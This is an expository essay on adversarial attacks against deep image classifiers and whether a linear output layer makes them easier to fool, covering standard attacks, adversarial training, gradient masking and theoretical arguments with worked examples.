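# Output and input layers in the adversarial robustness of deep classifiers

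## How a deep classifier decides and how it is attacked

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations (layers) whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are learned from labelled pictures. These networks are accurate, but an attacker can usually make them return a wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have known this since about 2013 and call the altered picture an adversarial example. Most attempted defences have dealt with the network as a whole. Some researchers have instead asked whether a different first or last layer would make attacks harder. They have concentrated mainly on the last layer, which in most deep classifiers is a plain weighted sum.

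### From pixels to a label

CIFAR-10, the usual test bed, is a collection of small colour images in ten classes. A photograph of a cat from this collection has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, normally scaled to lie between 0 and 1. All the layers before the last one form the feature extractor, which turns this list into a shorter one, often a few hundred numbers long, called the feature vector *h*. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, write a classifier as a feature extraction function *g* followed by a classification function *c*. The function *c* is the output layer, or head.

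The head is usually linear. It has a row of weights and a constant for each class, and it computes the class scores, called logits, as *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* stacks the rows and *b* the constants. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the predicted label is the class with the largest logit.

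To keep the arithmetic short, suppose *h* has only two entries and there are three classes. The photograph yields *h* = (2, 1), and the cat logit is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The last two columns of the table show the result after someone alters the pixels so that *h* moves to (1.4, 1.6).

| Class | Weights | Constant | Logit, *h* = (2, 1) | Probability | Logit, *h* = (1.4, 1.6) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
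| Cat | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.615 | 2.2 | 0.465 |
| Dog | 0.5, 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.373 | 2.3 | 0.514 |
| Truck | −1, 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.011 | −0.9 | 0.021 |

No logit has changed by more than 0.6, but the dog logit is now larger than the cat logit. The gap between the two is a weighted sum of the features, and the case against linear heads starts from this fact.

Training usually measures how wrong an answer is with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the cat, the loss is about 0.49 before the change and 0.77 after it. If the correct label had been "truck", the loss on the original photograph would have been 4.49. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises or falls with each weight, and adjusts all the weights in both the extractor and the head to reduce the average loss.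 An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to increase the loss.

### How small is small, and who is attacking

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define an adversarial example using two classifiers, the network and a human annotator. The altered picture must change the network's answer but not the human's, and it must lie close to the original in the human's feature space. This definition seems right, but nobody can measure distances in a person's feature space, so in practice researchers measure the change in the pixels and limit it to a perturbation budget ε.

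The limit depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Stored pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the standard l∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 numbers by up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. For ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker can use all of it to move a single number through half its range, or spread it evenly and move each number by about 2.3/255. A change that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an l2 length of about 1.74, so robustness under one budget is weak evidence of robustness under the other.

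Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack within a given budget, so it is meaningful only when the budget is stated. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained against a ten-step attack had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

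Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only its outputs. Among black-box attacks, score-based attacks use the logits or probabilities, and decision-based attacks use only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, makes adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the target. This often works because adversarial examples for one network tend to fool others too. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, put attackers with a substitute in a separate grey-box class, between white-box and black-box. They also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at a particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which aim at any wrong label. Robust accuracy normally refers to untargeted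 attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it.

### How the attacks search

Most white-box attacks rely on the approximation that, for a small enough change δ, the loss at *x* + δ is roughly the loss at *x* plus the inner product of δ with the gradient. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation for a robustness measure that requires no attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) chooses the δ that maximizes the inner product. Under an l∞ budget of ε, this means moving every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the attacker computes one gradient, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image. The method is crude because the approximation holds only close to *x*, while FGSM jumps to the edge of the budget in one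 step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step moves a pixel value outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection" in the name. Attackers often run PGD several times from random starting points within the budget, because different starting points can produce different perturbed images.

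The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that produces an error. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the margin by which the true class's logit exceeds the largest other logit, and searches for a constant that balances the two terms. Because it uses logits and not probabilities, it keeps working where softmax has flattened the loss. The original version measures size in l2, but researchers also run its loss under an l∞ budget. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a typical set of tests: FGSM, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, and 30 steps of Carlini-Wagner under l∞, all at 8/255, followed by AutoAttack.

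Two of the standard attacks do not use gradients. Square Attack, which is score-based, changes the pixels in a random square patch of the image and keeps the change only if the scores move towards an error. It repeats this several thousand times. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as pure noise, and moves towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that makes the network classify the image correctly. It ends with an image close to the original and just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

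AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss. The other targets particular wrong classes using the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR), a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so that multiplying every logit by the same number has no effect. The remaining two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack is slow; Wang and colleagues report 5.4 hours on one H100 graphics processor for 1,000 images and a single large model.

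Each of these searches can miss an adversarial example that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured value. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this with fifty CIFAR-10 images and one robust network in *RobustBench*, the documentation for a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The network's accuracy was 58% under plain PGD and 54% under APGD on the cross-entropy loss, and adding APGD on the DLR loss lowered it to 52%.

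### Adversarial training, the defence to beat

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) sort most defences into three groups: those that train the network to classify adversarial examples correctly, those that try to detect and reject them, and those that try to clean the input first. They count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Adversarial training, which belongs to the first group, has withstood such analysis much better.

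The idea is to solve a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*)

Here θ stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, and *y* for the correct label, and the sum runs over the training images. For each batch of images, the program runs a few steps of an attack, usually PGD, against the network with its current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images. According to *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in 2014 with FGSM as the attack, and Madry and colleagues moved to PGD in 2017. Running the attack on every batch slows training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the whole procedure takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

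RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table shows how much adversarial training improves robustness at a perturbation size of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while Madry and colleagues' network has 87.14% and 44.04%. The top entry as of April 2026, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, has 93.68% and 73.71%, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues report a slightly higher robust accuracy, 74.97% under AutoAttack, for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), but the figure is self-reported and the model is not on the leaderboard.

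On ImageNet at 4/255, the best downloadable model that Croce and colleagues listed in 2025 reached 59.68% robust accuracy, compared with 0.00% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network. Wang, Li and colleagues had by then reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, adversarially trained on more than a billion images from the web. Much of the recent progress on both datasets has come from scale and extra data. A new output layer tested on a small network without extra data need not match these results, but it should at least be compared with adversarial training of the same network.

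Robustness also lowers clean accuracy, and papers tend to understate by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks. Where a figure for the same architecture existed, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower on average by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the l∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. This gap is part of the appeal of defences said to add robustness through a change of layer alone.

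### Gradient masking and the two standard answers

Some defences score well because they make the gradient vanish or point in useless directions, so FGSM and PGD miss adversarial examples that still exist. This is called gradient masking. Multiplying *W* and *b* by 100 in the cat example produces it. The largest logit stays the largest for every input, so the network makes exactly the same errors. But the logits for the photograph become 250, 200 and −150, the probability of "cat" falls short of 1 by only about 2 × 10⁻²², and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks with that shortfall. An attack that relies on this gradient may stall, and a tester who does not notice would overestimate the network's robustness. The DLR loss is unaffected because the factor of 100 cancels.

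One symptom is that an attack with less information does better than one with more. The RobustBench table has two clear cases. The k-winners-take-all defence, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer, had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but 7.40% after testers reran APGD and restarted Square Attack thirty times. Another entry adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its robust accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when testers also tried adversarial examples made for the network without the block. This kind of transfer attack ought to be weaker than a direct one.

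When a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, the standard way to attack it is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before classifying. The rounded value is constant almost everywhere as the input varies, so its derivative is zero and no gradient signal reaches the pixels. With BPDA, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because the rounded image is close to the original. The resulting gradient is inexact but usually accurate enough to guide the attack.

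Even a small correction can reverse a ranking. MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations of the features around their mean, appeared to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%. APGD with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, below the accuracy of the network without the operator. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack score alone and still lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

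Randomised defences call for a different attack. If a defence resizes or shifts each image at random before classifying it, the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, and an adversarial example that works once may fail when it is classified again. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the loss for a single draw with the average loss over many. At each step, the attacker passes the same image through the defence, say, thirty times, averages the thirty gradients and moves along the average, which favours changes that work across draws. This takes thirty times as much computation. If a defence both randomises and blocks gradients, the attacker needs to combine EOT with BPDA. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised defences from their leaderboard because, they argue, most only make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

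## Why a linear output layer is thought to be easy to mislead

An attack such as PGD works on the whole chain of operations from pixels to scores and does not single out the last one. Suspicion of the output layer comes from six theoretical arguments that a weighted sum is easy to mislead. Some apply to weighted sums anywhere in a network and others only to the output layer, and they differ a good deal in what they prove.

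### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a classifier with no hidden layers, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values, *w*·*x*. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by *w*·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε, the attacker does best with an FGSM step, which here follows the signs of the weights. Every term of the sum then pushes the same way, and the score moves by

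ε Σ |*w*ᵢ| = ε‖*w*‖₁

where ‖*w*‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a blog post, gives a version small enough to check by hand. Ten inputs and ten weights of +1 or −1 produce a score of −3. Shifting each input by 0.5 in the right direction adds 5 to the score, and the probability of the class rises from 5% to 88%.

A linear classifier can be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size. Suppose that a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 gives each of the 3,072 inputs a weight of size 0.01, with mixed signs, and that an attacker can change each input by up to the usual 8/255, or about 0.0314. By matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the attacker can move the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the signs were random, the effects would mostly cancel, and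 the standard deviation of their total would be only 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attack therefore has an effect about 55 (√3,072) times larger. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove the corresponding result for changes measured in l2: a linear classifier tolerates random noise that is larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs.

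For a linear classifier this is a proof, and only the size of the weights is open to dispute. The blog post's experiment shows that their size matters. A purely linear classifier, trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, reached 3.0% accuracy over a thousand classes. Adding a fraction of the "goldfish" weights to a picture was enough to fool it. A version trained with a strong penalty on large weights needed visibly larger changes, though its accuracy fell to 1.6%.

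Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that deep networks, though not linear in the pixels, are nearly so because designers favour units that behave linearly over wide ranges and are therefore easy to train. The most common of these units is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. They cite the success of FGSM, which assumes linearity, as evidence. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network to 89.4%. That budget is eight times the CIFAR-10 one, although people can still read the digits. The two models also tended to make the same mistakes. When both misclassified an example made for the deep network, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores an input by its closeness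 to stored points, the figure was 54.3%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation directly. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions, and its output is exactly linear within each one. If the explanation held literally, an image and its FGSM counterpart would share a region. They lie in different regions, and the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which seems too strong, because FGSM needs only rough linearity. The number of regions along a path shows how often the slope changes, but little about how much it changes. Goodfellow and colleagues' own plot of the logits along the FGSM direction has visible bends, yet wrong classes still have the highest logits over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

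Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, report that Tanay and Griffin also disputed the linear account with toy problems and blamed the angle at which the boundary meets the data, which they traced to overfitting. In support of the linear account, recent theory shows that depth by itself offers little protection. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that in a convolutional network with random weights a single gradient step usually flips the decision, at an l2 distance of order ‖*x*‖/√*d*, the same order as for a random weighted sum of the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image with values around 0.5 this quotient is 0.5, which equals the usual l2 budget, though the theorem leaves the constants open. The theorem also assumes smooth activations and a fixed depth, and it covers only untrained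 networks.

None of this is specific to the output layer. If the problem is that weighted sums accumulate small changes, it affects every layer, and replacing the last would leave the others in place. The output layer's sum is also short. With 512 features, a deliberate change would have about 23 times the effect of a random one, but only if the attacker could change each feature separately. The attacker changes pixels, and the feature extractor determines which combinations of feature changes are possible.

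### Too rigid for the task

Fawzi and colleagues instead conclude from the failure of linear classifiers that these classifiers are too inflexible for the task. In their example, the classifier has to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones in square images that each contain one line on a plain background. Brightness also reveals the class, because the images with vertical lines have a small constant *a* added to every pixel and those with horizontal lines have *a* subtracted.

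A linear classifier cannot detect orientation here, so no weighted sum of the pixels separates the classes when *a* = 0. For any positive *a*, adding up all the pixels gives perfect accuracy, but an attacker only has to remove the constant to fool the classifier. In a two-by-two image with *a* = 0.05, that means changing each pixel by 0.05, an l2 distance of 0.1. Fawzi and colleagues show that no other linear classifier with perfect accuracy is more robust.

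A quadratic classifier can multiply pixels together, so it can classify a line by its orientation. Call the top row *p*, *q* and the bottom row *r*, *s*. The product (*p* − *s*)(*r* − *q*) equals 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one, and the added constant cancels. An attacker has to make *p* equal to *s* or *r* equal to *q* to bring the product to zero. This takes an l2 change of about 0.71, which is seven times the change needed to fool the linear classifier and visibly damages the line.

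Their general bounds likewise limit the robustness of any accurate classifier in a family according to how well that family can distinguish the classes. The measure for linear classifiers is the distance between the class means, and for quadratic ones it is the distance between the classes' matrices of second moments (the averages of products of pairs of pixels), which is much larger on many datasets.

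A network with a linear output layer can be just as robust as the quadratic rule if its extractor computes the single feature (*p* − *s*)(*r* − *q*) and its linear head checks the sign. The quadratic rule's robustness is therefore not an argument for a quadratic head. The comparison is between whole classifiers, from pixels to decision, and any layer can supply the flexibility. Goodfellow and colleagues make the related point that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any function, including one that resists small changes, so the obstacle is training. The networks in that theorem normally have a linear output layer too.

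### The distance to the boundary

A more direct argument starts from the feature vector *h* and ignores the pixels. The head compares classes *a* and *b* through the gap between their logits,

*z*ₐ − *z*_b = (*w*ₐ − *w*_b)·*h* + (*b*ₐ − *b*_b)

The boundary between the two classes is the set of feature vectors for which the gap is zero. With two features this is a straight line, and with more it is a flat surface, a hyperplane. If *h* moves straight towards it, the gap shrinks by ‖*w*ₐ − *w*_b‖₂ for each unit of distance, so the distance from *h* to the boundary is

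(*z*ₐ − *z*_b) / ‖*w*ₐ − *w*_b‖₂

In the cat example, the cat and dog rows differ by (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.71. Dividing the gap of 0.5 by this length puts the dog boundary 0.71 away, and the nearest point on it is (1.5, 1.5). Altering the photograph moved *h* by 0.85 directly towards that point, so *h* crossed the boundary. The truck boundary is 1.94 away. DeepFool, an attack that Jetley and colleagues use, applies the same geometry to the whole network. It approximates the network as linear, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

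The formula is exact, and multiplying *W* and *b* by 100 leaves the distance at 0.71, even though it makes the network look far more certain. But this is a distance between features, and the budget is measured in pixels. The link between the two is the extractor's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If that factor is 5, no pixel change with an l2 length below 0.14 can change the prediction from cat to dog. If it is 50, the guarantee shrinks to 0.014, with the same head and the same *h*. The true pixel distance may be greater than the guarantee in either case, because the extractor may not stretch distances most in the direction of the decision boundary. A network can thus be fragile because its head leaves thin margins or because its extractor magnifies small changes, and the formula does not distinguish between these causes.

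Unlike other heads, a linear head has the same direction of attack for every image. The quickest way from "cat" to "dog" in feature space is always along *w*_dog − *w*_cat. This helps a white-box attacker little, since one gradient gives the right direction for any head. It may matter more for perturbations meant to work on many images at once. Jetley and colleagues found such fixed directions in pixel space. Adding one mild diamond pattern to CIFAR-10 images led a network to label them "frog", largely regardless of what they showed.

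Goodfellow and colleagues also argue that a linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs, because its slope is the same everywhere. When they tried adversarial training with perturbations applied to hidden features instead of pixels, they expected perturbing the final hidden layer to cause underfitting, since only a weighted sum remained to absorb the change, and it did. This limits what a linear output layer can learn by itself, but it is a weaker reason to prefer a nonlinear output layer than it appears. A nonlinear layer that is flat around each training point and steep in between might have its boundary in exactly the same place, which would give it smaller gradients around those points but the same adversarial examples.

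### Regions that never end

Zou, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, study the size of the regions that a softmax layer assigns to each class. They call a direction in feature space adversarial if adding any multiple of it to a feature vector leaves the softmax output unchanged. Their theorem is that when the number of features *l* is greater than the number of classes *m*, these directions fill a subspace of at least *l* − *m* dimensions.

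Moving a feature vector in some direction leaves all the logits unchanged if the direction's weighted sum is zero for each of the *m* rows of *W*. This gives *m* linear equations in *l* unknowns, so the solutions have at least *l* − *m* dimensions. (An equal rise in all the logits also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, which adds one more.) Popular ImageNet networks have 2,048 or 4,096 features for 1,000 classes, so there are at least 1,048 or 3,096 dimensions along which the features can change without changing the logits. Every class region is therefore unbounded, and a feature vector can move infinitely far inside it without any change in the probabilities.

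Zou and colleagues then conjecture that, for most extractors and most softmax layers, any image *x* has an imperceptibly different neighbour whose features equal those of any chosen image *x*′ from another class, shifted along one of that class's adversarial directions. If this were true, an imperceptible change could make any image pass for any class. They do not prove the conjecture, and the theorem does not make it likely.

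An adversarial direction in this sense never crosses a boundary, so moving the cat's features along one leaves the photograph classified as a cat with exactly the same probability, which doesn't help an attacker. The theorem shows that the dog region is very large, but an attack needs that region to be near the cat's features, and a region can extend to infinity without coming near a given point. The conjecture therefore depends on the extractor, which would have to turn tiny pixel changes into feature changes that cross the boundary and go far into the other region.

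Features also cannot move infinitely far in practice, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a continuous extractor maps that bounded set of images to a bounded set of features. The theorem, however, assumes that every point of the feature space is reachable.

Building on earlier work on the curvature of decision boundaries, Jetley and colleagues describe most directions in pixel space as flat, with little effect on the class and little use in an attack. In their experiments, the vulnerable directions are the ones the network uses to tell classes apart, and suppressing its response to them lowers accuracy. If this is right, the large idle subspace of a linear head is mostly harmless.

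### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves one consequence of unbounded regions. For almost every input *x*, if every value in *x* is multiplied by a growing number α, the probability that a ReLU network with a linear output layer assigns to some class tends to 1.

The proof relies on the network dividing the input space into finitely many convex regions. A straight ray that leaves a convex region can never re-enter it, so beyond some value of α the ray stays in one region. Inside that region each logit is a linear function of the input, and unless two classes have identical slopes there, the gap between the leading class and every other grows in proportion to α. Softmax exponentiates the gaps, so the leading probability approaches 1. The head in the cat example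 behaves the same way. Multiplying *h* by ten raises the probability of "cat" from 0.615 to 0.993, although the features are no more catlike than before.

An RBF network's scores, by contrast, are sums of terms that decay with distance from the training points. Far from all of these points, every score is close to zero and each of *K* classes receives a probability near 1/*K*, as Hein and colleagues also prove. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that, under FGSM with a maximum perturbation of 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow RBF network still made errors on 55.4% of the images, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for the linear softmax classifier. When they fed Gaussian noise to a deep network, it gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases. Replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, which allows all ten digits to receive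 low probabilities, lowered this to 68%.

Adversarial examples lie close to real images, and Hein and colleagues call them a related but different problem. They also point out that their theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. They still tested the effect on a CIFAR-10 network, where uniform noise had to be scaled up by a median factor of 8.1 before the network was 99.9% confident in some class. After they forced the scaled values back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images.

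They also found a remedy that kept the architecture, including its linear output layer, unchanged. During training, they searched near noise images for the most confident prediction and trained the network to be uncertain there. On CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 1.000 to 0.112 on adversarially optimised noise images, and from 1.000 to 0.633 on adversarial versions of real test images with a budget of 0.1. The error rate on clean images did not rise. Scaling the input far enough still produced near-certainty, as the theorem implies, but within the range that real images occupy, most of the overconfidence was due to training.

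### Inner products against distances

The newest argument comes from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), which compares the linear head with a head that stores one point per class, the class centroid *c* (roughly, the average of that class's feature vectors), and picks the class whose centroid is nearest in l2 distance. It claims that a change in the features causes a larger relative change in inner products than in distances.

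Let Δ be a change in *h*. For a linear head without constants, the logit *w*·*h* changes by the proportion

|*w*·Δ| / |*w*·*h*| = ‖Δ‖ |cos γ| / (‖*h*‖ |cos θ|)

where γ is the angle between Δ and *w*, and θ the angle between *h* and *w*. For the distance head, the triangle inequality says that moving *h* by Δ can change its distance from *c* by at most ‖Δ‖, so the proportional change is at most ‖Δ‖ / ‖*h* − *c*‖. The linear head is therefore the more sensitive whenever

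|cos θ| ≤ |cos γ| · ‖*h* − *c*‖ / ‖*h*‖

Wang simplifies this further. If φ is the angle between *h* and *c*, then *h* lies at a distance of at least ‖*h*‖ sin φ from every point on the line through *c*, so it is enough that |cos θ| ≤ |cos γ| sin φ. In a high-dimensional space, two random vectors are almost perpendicular, so cos θ is nearly zero, sin φ is nearly one, and the condition almost always holds.

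Real features are not random, so Wang measured the angles in networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, feature vectors made an average angle of 66.8° with the weights of their own class and 90.0° with those of other classes. In a ResNet-50 trained with the distance head, they made an average angle of 74.3° with their own centroid. At these averages, the condition for the correct class holds when |cos γ| is at least 0.41, which means Δ must lie within about 66° of the line along *w*. Wang expects an attacker to align Δ with that line much more closely. For the other classes, almost any Δ satisfies the condition.

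Wang's experiment supports this view. He replaced the linear head of a ResNet-34 with a simple distance head and trained both versions on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Under APGD with a very small l∞ budget, the linear version's accuracy collapsed, while the distance version kept most of its accuracy.

### Nearest centroid is a linear rule

A few lines of algebra make the result puzzling. Expand the squared distance from *h* to the centroid of class *k*:

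‖*h* − *c*ₖ‖² = ‖*h*‖² − 2*c*ₖ·*h* + ‖*c*ₖ‖²

In the squared distance ‖*h* − *c*ₖ‖², the term ‖*h*‖² is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which centroid is nearest. The nearest centroid is therefore the one with the largest value of 2*c*ₖ·*h* − ‖*c*ₖ‖², which is a linear head with weights 2*c*ₖ and constant −‖*c*ₖ‖². Taking square roots preserves the order, so plain distances give the same decisions as squared ones. The boundary between two classes is the hyperplane halfway between their centroids, the class regions are unbounded, and the margin formula applies unchanged.

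The translation usually works in the other direction too. Adding the same vector to every row of *W* shifts all the logits equally and changes no decision. If the differences between the rows are linearly independent, which requires at least *m* − 1 features, one can choose that vector so that the constants take the form −‖*c*ₖ‖², apart from a shared offset. For the cat example, the vector is (0.35, 0.35), and halving the resulting rows gives the stored points in this table.

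| Class | Stored point | Squared distance from (2, 1) | Distance from (2, 1) | Squared distance from (1.4, 1.6) | Distance from (1.4, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.675, 0.425) | 2.086 | 1.444 | 1.906 | 1.381 |
| Dog | (0.425, 0.675) | 2.586 | 1.608 | 1.806 | 1.344 |
| Truck | (−0.325, 0.175) | 6.086 | 2.467 | 5.006 | 2.237 |

The squared distances from (2, 1) to the cat and dog points differ by 0.5, which equals the gap between the logits. At (1.4, 1.6) the dog point is nearer, and the squared distances differ by 0.1, again equal to the gap between the logits. The two heads choose the same class for every feature vector, so with the same extractor they have the same adversarial examples.

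By Wang's measure, the distance head's scores mostly change less than the linear head's, even though both heads' decisions flip at the same moment. Between the two feature vectors, the cat logit changes by 12% and the distance to the cat point by 4%. For "truck" the changes are 40% and 9%, and for "dog" they are about equal, at 15% and 16%. The proportional change of a single score is the wrong quantity to compare, because adding 100 to all three logits would cut the change in the cat logit from 12% to 0.3% without affecting any decision. Wang concedes part of this, noting that the analysis covers individual logits and leaves open the effect on the overall prediction.

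The derivation therefore doesn't explain the difference in measured accuracy between the two networks, and neither does the shape of the boundary, which is flat in both. There are several other possible explanations.

The difference in robustness may come from training, because the two ResNet-34s learned their extractors under different heads. With a linear head, a network can reduce its loss by making the features longer, as in the scaling example above. With a distance-based loss, it can do so by gathering each class's features around their centroid. If this leaves wider margins, or if the extractor amplifies small pixel changes less, the network really is more robust, and the features are the reason. One could test this by freezing the extractor trained with the distance head and fitting a linear head to it.

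The boundary may also sit in a different place. A distance head puts it midway between two class averages, while gradient descent can put a linear head's boundary wherever the training loss is low, perhaps very close to one of the classes. If the distance head helps because its boundary leaves more room, the benefit comes from the values of the weights. An ordinary linear layer could have the same values, since both boundaries are flat.

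The output layer also affects the loss that the attack tries to raise. Softmax over negative squared distances gives the same probabilities as the linear head, including their growth far from the data. Softmax over plain distances, which Wang's defence uses, gives different probabilities, such as 0.45 instead of 0.615 for "cat" in the table. It also limits confidence, because the distances from *h* to two stored points can never differ by more than the distance between those points. That distance is 0.35 for "cat" and "dog", so the probability of "cat" can never exceed 0.59. APGD on the cross-entropy loss therefore follows different gradients on two heads that make identical decisions, and it may find fewer of the adversarial examples on one of them. An evaluator can easily correct for this by rewriting the trained distance head as a linear one using the expansion above, attacking that version,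 and counting every success against the original.

Wang put a plain distance head on an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, which improved its accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss by 4.6%. Wang keeps the extractor frozen in experiments of this kind, so different features cannot explain the improvement. The remaining explanations are the placement of the boundary and the attack's loss, which a single attack on a single loss cannot separate. The same plain replacement failed on an ImageNet network, which Wang attributes to the number of classes.

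The algebra covers only the simplest distance rule, because ‖*h*‖² cancels only when there is one stored point per class and the same scale for all classes. If a class has several stored points, its region can bend around them. If the scale differs between classes, the squared terms remain and the boundaries curve. If the head gives no answer when every stored point is too far away, its class regions are bounded, which is impossible for a linear head with more features than classes.

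## Which layers the vulnerability comes from

In the cat example, dividing the distance to the dog boundary by the extractor's Lipschitz constant gave a guarantee in pixels. The same rule holds for a head of any shape. Suppose that the head gives the same answer for every feature vector closer than *r* to *h*. If the extractor's Lipschitz constant is *L*, a pixel change δ moves the features by at most *L*‖δ‖, so the whole classifier tolerates every change with

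‖δ‖ < *r*/*L*

If *r* = 2.5 and *L* = 50, the guarantee is 0.05, a tenth of the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10. Covering the full budget of 0.5 would require raising *r* to 25 or lowering *L* to 5.

### Why a better head may not help

Suppose a designer replaces the linear head with one that doubles *r* to 5, and retrains the network from scratch. If the new extractor stretches distances by a factor of up to 125, the guarantee falls slightly, to 0.04. *r* and *L* can easily grow together like this. For example, if training made every feature in the original network ten times larger and the head adjusted its weights to match, *r* would become 25 and *L* would become 500, but the classifier would give the same answer as before for every image. A wide margin in feature space is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the stretch is also known.

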